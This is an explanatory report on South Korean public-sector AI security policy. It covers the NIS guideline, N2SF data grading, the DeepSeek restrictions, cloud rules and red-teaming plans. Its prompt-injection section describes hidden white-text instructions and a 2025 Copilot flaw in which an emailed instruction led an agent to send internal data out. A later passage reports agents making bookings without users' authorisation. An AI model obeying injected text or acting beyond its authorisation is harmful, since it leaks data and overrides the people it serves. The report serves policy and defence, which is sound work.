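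Plug-ins raise a related problem because they pass part of a conversation to another company. An official who uses a travel plug-in to plan a minister's visit gives the itinerary to the booking site as well as to OpenAI.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to charge. If a contractor leaves a city's key in code that anyone can read online, a stranger can use the model at the city's expense and may reach files the city has stored with the provider. Agencies should keep keys out of code, limit what each key can do and replace any key that may have leaked. Ordinary users never see these keys, so the guidelines' warning about them was for developers.

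### Prompt injection and agents

Prompt injection is text hidden in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The developer's rules, the user's question and any attached documents all reach the model as one stream of text. The model has learned to give some parts priority over others, but nothing strictly separates data from commands. For example, a company applying for a grant could hide an instruction to praise the project in white text in its application. An official who asks the model for a summary would then get a flattering one without seeing the instruction that caused it.

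An ordinary chatbot does damage mostly through bad answers, which a careful reader may catch, but an agent can act before anyone has read its output. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something related, it could retrieve that email and send internal data to the attacker through an image link. The victim did not have to click on anything, so advice about suspicious links would not have helped. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

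The NIS warned about models turned into "agents" in 2023, when few officials could have used one. Of its warnings that year, this one has grown most in importance. In July 2026 방 reported that the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had published a manual with scenarios for public administration and a separate category for threats to agents, and had named prompt injection and misuse of permissions among the growing dangers. The NIS plans to test agents, and the government is also building them. *"등본 줘" 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입* (최, 2026) describes a service, planned for around the end of 2026, that issues official documents when a citizen asks for them aloud.

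Other warnings are now dated. Models that can search the web no longer depend on their training data for recent events, although they may still find an outdated page or misread a current one. OpenAI closed its plug-in store in 2024, but later assistants connect to outside services in other ways, so the question of what data a plug-in may access now applies to whole mailboxes and calendars. Models still hallucinate, and agents can act on the false output. Seoul Shinmun's *가짜 정보 만들고 식당 예약하고… ‘통제 밖 AI’에 일상 꼬였다* (2026) reports that AI had invented information about hospitals and made bookings without users' authorisation, and that it was still unclear who was liable.

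The guideline's rule on permissions is the best starting point for an agent. An agency can let an agent read a calendar without letting it send email, and can require an official to approve each message before it goes out. That approval offers little protection if the official clicks a button without reviewing the message. 정 argues that such a click makes negligence more obvious, because it looks like a review that nobody carried out. The official needs to see the recipient, the full text and any attachments, and must have the authority to stop the message.

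## Separated networks, prior review, and how the rules have changed

An agency that builds its own chatbot decides where the model runs and which files the model can reach, so the agency relies less on each official to be careful. The NIS's 2023 guideline set different conditions for these systems depending on who would use them. A system for officials' internal work had to run without an internet connection, and data could leave it only through approved links. A system for the public could use a commercial model after the agency had graded its data. Both kinds of system needed a security review by the NIS.

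### Systems for officials and systems for the public

In 2023, a ministry that wanted to summarise internal reports on computers without internet access couldn't use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, because it ran only in OpenAI's and Microsoft's data centres. The ministry would have needed a model it could download, powerful processors to run it, and staff to maintain both. With this setup, a budget memo entered into the tool would never reach a foreign company, so a breach at the provider or a foreign court order couldn't expose it.

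Network separation does not stop leaks within the ministry. If the tool searches every stored file without checking the user's access rights, a junior clerk may get a summary of a disciplinary case from another department. The ministry has to restrict each search to files the user is allowed to see.

An isolated system also needs new statutes and software fixes from outside. Agencies usually move files between networks through a transfer system that scans each file and records who sent it, often after a superior has approved the transfer. This works for a monthly batch of statutes but would not work for a live conversation with an outside model, because no superior could read every exchange in time.

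A city that wants a public chatbot for parking questions has an easier task. It can give a commercial model its ordinances, fees and maps, which are already public, but it must keep out complaint records, which contain names and number plates. Grading the city's own files does not cover what residents type. Someone contesting a fine may mention a parent's dialysis appointment and add a resident registration number, so the city also needs a warning beside the input box and a filter that removes such numbers before the text goes to the provider.

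### What prior review can catch

Article 15 of the NIS's standing directive, the National Information Security Basic Guidelines, requires the review. An agency submits its plan, including the network layout and intended safeguards, before it invites tenders. If the NIS objects to the planned location of a database, the agency can revise the plan at that stage, whereas making the same change after the contract is signed might mean buying new equipment.

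Early review is also limited because reviewers see a plan, not a working system. After launch, a provider may replace the model behind a city's chatbot, or the city may connect the chatbot to its booking records. The new version may leak data or follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. In February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) criticised South Korea's information-security checks in general as one-off and static. The committee, which steers national AI strategy, proposed letting well-meaning hackers look for and report weaknesses. According to 방, eight public bodies and seven companies were trying out such a scheme in 2026.

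### Caution in the ministries

In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol praised a New Year's address that ChatGPT had written for him and told officials to explore uses for it in their work. Ten months later, Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Directive to Utilize Generative AI in Public Sector* described the ministries as passive and found few direct uses in public work. One exception was ChatGyeongbuk, a policy-support service that a research institute in North Gyeongsang Province had developed.

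Ministries worried about leaks if they used a private company's model and about the cost if they built their own. The 2023 guideline left them with much the same choice for internal work, but the article does not mention the NIS, so it is weak evidence that the guideline deterred them. Ministries also feared wrong answers, which would have been a problem even without a security rule.

The National Information Society Agency, which helps the public sector adopt digital technology, also advised against using generative AI to answer questions involving complainants' personal or sensitive information, or for tasks requiring quantitative answers. In June 2023 it began working with the government on criteria for suitable uses, and guidelines were expected by the end of the year. Asia Business Daily reported that Japan's government, meanwhile, was paying Microsoft about 2.5 billion won a year to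 use ChatGPT for ministry work, including drafts of parliamentary answers and minutes of meetings.

### DeepSeek and the choice of provider

The seven rules for users do not distinguish between US and Chinese chatbots. That became a practical problem in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price. In early February the defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers, and the NIS wrote to government agencies urging caution.

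On 9 February the NIS publicly objected that DeepSeek collected too much personal data, including keyboard-input patterns that could identify a user, stored data on servers in China, and used everything users entered for training. The NIS also found that DeepSeek's answers varied with the language of the question. For example, it gave Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean, but China when asked in Chinese. Later that month DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy commission raised concerns, and restored them in April.

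Restricting what officials enter does not protect their keyboard patterns. An official who asks only about published laws discloses no sensitive information in the text, but still reveals a typing rhythm. Careful wording cannot address that risk, but choosing a different provider or blocking this one can.

DeepSeek also let anyone download R1. An agency could run the model on its separated network without sending questions or typing patterns to China. Any slant in the answers would remain, because it comes from the model itself, so agencies that follow the internal-system rules still have to test what a downloaded model writes. 방 reports that the NIS now plans to help by posting its findings on open-source models, along with countermeasures, on its threat-sharing system for public bodies.

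### From separate networks to graded data

Blocking DeepSeek changed what officials could open on the internet computer, but a larger change affected the separation between that computer and the work network. In September 2024 the NIS announced a plan to replace uniform separation with protection that depends on the data, now called the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). It published version 1.0 of the N2SF guideline in 2025. 박 (2026), in *[긴급 공공 보안진단]〈하〉AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, reports that the government wrote the scheme into the National Cybersecurity Basic Guidelines on 1 May 2026. N2SF is therefore part of the standing directives, which the 2023 guideline's advice for users never was.

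N2SF sorts information into three grades. Classified (C) information is secret or non-public by law. Sensitive (S) information could harm an agency's work or the interests of a person or company if released. Open (O) information is everything else. The grade determines where an agency may place a system and which controls the system needs. Agencies can connect open data to outside AI and cloud services, while the other grades need close access control and measures against leaks. N2SF keeps network separation for the most important information.

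The difference from 2023 is easiest to see in a single document. Suppose a city library has drafted its plan for next year, and an official wants an outside AI service to turn it into a leaflet. The plan has four parts:

| Part of the plan | 2023 guideline | N2SF |
|---|---|---|
| This year's opening hours, already on the website | May go in | Open; may go in |
| Next year's hours, not yet announced | May not go in, because they are non-public | Open if their release would harm nobody; may go in |
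| Staff transfers, with the medical reasons for them | May not go in | Sensitive; needs access control and leak prevention |
| The building's wartime role, which the law keeps secret | May not go in | Classified; stays strongly separated |

The answer changes only for next year's opening hours, but this is a large change because much of an office's daily work consists of harmless, unpublished drafts. The official still cannot paste the hours into a private ChatGPT account. Before the official uploads them, the city must grade the data, choose a service and set up the controls for connecting to it. The official must also separate the opening hours from the staff transfers, since uploading the whole file would send both.

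The city could still easily end up with the 2023 answer. An officer may be blamed for a leak after grading the hours Open, but will face no complaint for grading them Sensitive to be safe. 박 reported in May 2026 that many agencies graded data too high for this reason and lacked detailed examples for separating Sensitive from Open.

The planned data-classification guideline should reduce this guesswork. The NIS intends to send a draft to ministries and the bodies under them by the end of 2026. The guideline's main model, the US publication NIST SP 800-60, lists types of government information by area of work, such as finance, health and personnel, and recommends a security level for each. A similar Korean list could classify unannounced opening hours as Open, so the library's officer would no longer have to defend that choice alone.

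The US scheme also rates how much harm would follow if information leaked, was altered or became unavailable, while the definitions of C, S and O are mainly about disclosure. A tsunami evacuation map is Open because everyone should see it, but a chatbot that shows the wrong route could kill people. An agency that connects Open data to an AI service still has to protect its accuracy.

Agencies are making the change slowly. 박 found no deadline for completing it, because agencies differ in their contracts, their budgets and the age of their equipment. The government spent only about 5.5 billion won on N2SF trials in 2026. Yoon Oh-jun, a former deputy director of the NIS who now advises the law firm Yulchon, said that few agencies were making real progress despite two years of major security incidents. The answer an official gets about the leaflet may therefore still depend on which city employs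 them.

### Should agencies cut the networks again?

Those incidents have also revived calls for stricter separation, because AI makes hacking easier for people with little training. Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, argued against this in a September 2026 column, *AI 시대, 다시 망을 끊는 것이 답인가*. He says the policy works only if the organisation knows everything on its network and its internal AI is as good as the best outside. He concedes that disconnecting every computer may be the surest defence against hackers, and an agency that did so could still build its own AI or install an open-source model.

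Kim doubts that organisations can know their networks so well. Staff add temporary servers, and maintenance links join networks that were once separate. Investigators of a telecoms hack in 2025 found connections between networks that the company had thought closed. They also found two temporary servers, holding personal data, that the company had lost track of. In October 2025 the interior ministry acknowledged that hackers had also entered the government's administrative network, using officials' stolen certificates to get in through the remote-work system.

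Kim also cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75 per cent of knowledge workers worldwide used AI at work, and 78 per cent of those users brought their own tools. Together, these figures imply that about 58.5 per cent of knowledge workers used AI that their employer did not choose. The survey did not measure South Korean officials, whose work computers often have no internet access, and Microsoft sells AI for offices. Still, the survey results make a total ban look hard to enforce wherever staff have phones.

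The same problem affects N2SF, because an agency that has lost track of a server cannot grade the data on it. N2SF may even require a better inventory than separation does, since an officer must know what each system holds as well as which network it is on. Kim proposes building systems that detect intruders early and keep them from spreading, so that a breach of one forgotten server does less damage. That is a good reason to prefer N2SF, but only for agencies that install those defences before they open the connection.

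Kim's demand for the world's best AI is too strong as a general test. A modest model on a separated network can shorten a memo, but a weaker model may be a much greater disadvantage when an agency is writing complex software or analysing large bodies of data. Kim points to Samsung, which long restricted outside AI and now uses its own model, Gauss, for confidential work while allowing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the rest. He wants government to do the same outside national security and to choose products on performance, cost and privacy, regardless of their country of origin.

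Lee Won-tae, who chairs the security panel of the National AI Strategy Committee, noted in a Facebook post on 30 August that officials now write code with AI and use agents to link outside data to government systems. He warned that if this spreads without common security standards and verification tools, risk could grow as fast as innovation (quoted in 방, 2026, *공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험*).

Lee, a former head of the Korea Internet & Security Agency, wants agencies to know who gave an AI its permissions and to be able to trace its actions, withdraw those permissions or stop it. He also proposes an inventory of each AI system's components. Network separation provides none of this for an agent that officials have deliberately allowed to cross between networks, and a single review before launch provides little of it. Lee also calls for more public spending on South Korean security companies, but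 the case for common standards does not depend on that industrial aim.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Kim's argument concerns which information an outside model may receive, and Lee's concerns how an agency supervises the model afterwards. They could conflict over procurement. Kim wants every ministry to be free to pick whichever AI performs best and change it when a better one appears, but someone would have to test each replacement, and a common standard would slow some of those changes. The delay would be worthwhile for an agent that can change residents' records, but rarely for a tool that drafts leaflets from Open data.

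Lee's committee has begun work on recovering from cyberattacks as well as preventing them. The committee launched a team for this on 12 November 2026, according to 김미정 (2026), *"공격 막고 복구까지"…국가AI전략위, 사이버 공격 대응 강화*. The team is due to produce a strategy by the end of March 2027, with a plan for carrying it out in 2027 and 2028.

### Looser cloud rules and stricter AI checks

The NIS is also revising its cloud guideline, which affects AI because most commercial models run in the cloud. The old rules required a cloud company to keep its whole government service, including the management systems, physically separate and inside South Korea. Under the draft, the management systems may be abroad if software securely separates them, but the servers that store and process government data must stay in the country. 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*, attributes the change to trade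 friction with the United States and rising demand for cloud services from AI. Agencies would also use the C/S/O grades for cloud services instead of the current high, medium and low.

A foreign chatbot that processes questions on servers abroad would still not fit these rules, even for Open data. The NIS therefore plans to be flexible in applying exceptions to its cloud security checks for special-purpose services, including generative AI that handles open information. A project like the city's parking chatbot could benefit. The scope of the exceptions is not yet settled. The NIS was still consulting on the draft in late September 2026, and its new system for checking cloud services will not start until the second half of 2027.

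The NIS is moving towards firmer requirements for AI systems themselves. In the first half of 2026 it studied how about 290 state and public institutions had adopted AI and managed its security, 방 reports. It then chose 17 of the institutions that had asked for a security check and began red-teaming their systems (attacking them as an adversary would, with the owner's consent). Because these institutions volunteered, they may be more careful or more worried about security than the average agency. Their results will help find common weaknesses but will not show how many agencies have them.

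The NIS planned to issue two documents in December 2026. A red-teaming guideline would explain how agencies can test their own AI systems, and an "AI security playbook" would list the measures they must take. The playbook would change the status of the rules more, because the 2023 guideline was mostly advisory. The NIS also plans a shared red-teaming test site in 2027 and a way of checking the AI supply chain in 2028. The test site would suit small agencies, which may have no staff able to carry out test attacks.

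These documents are easy to confuse with the science ministry's. MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025) describes the ministry's guidance of 10 December 2025 for model developers, service providers and users. In July 2026 the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency issued their own red-teaming guide and the threat manual that 방 reported on. A company that builds a chatbot for a city may have to follow the NIS's requirements for that contract while using the ministry's guidance for its other customers.

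The NIS promised in 2023 to keep updating its guideline, but most later changes have come through separate documents like these. Its September 2026 AI plans, as 방 describes them, do not include a new edition of the 2023 text. An information-security officer therefore has to read the old entry rule together with N2SF and, once it is published, the playbook. Neither December document appears to have come out by 5 December 2026.
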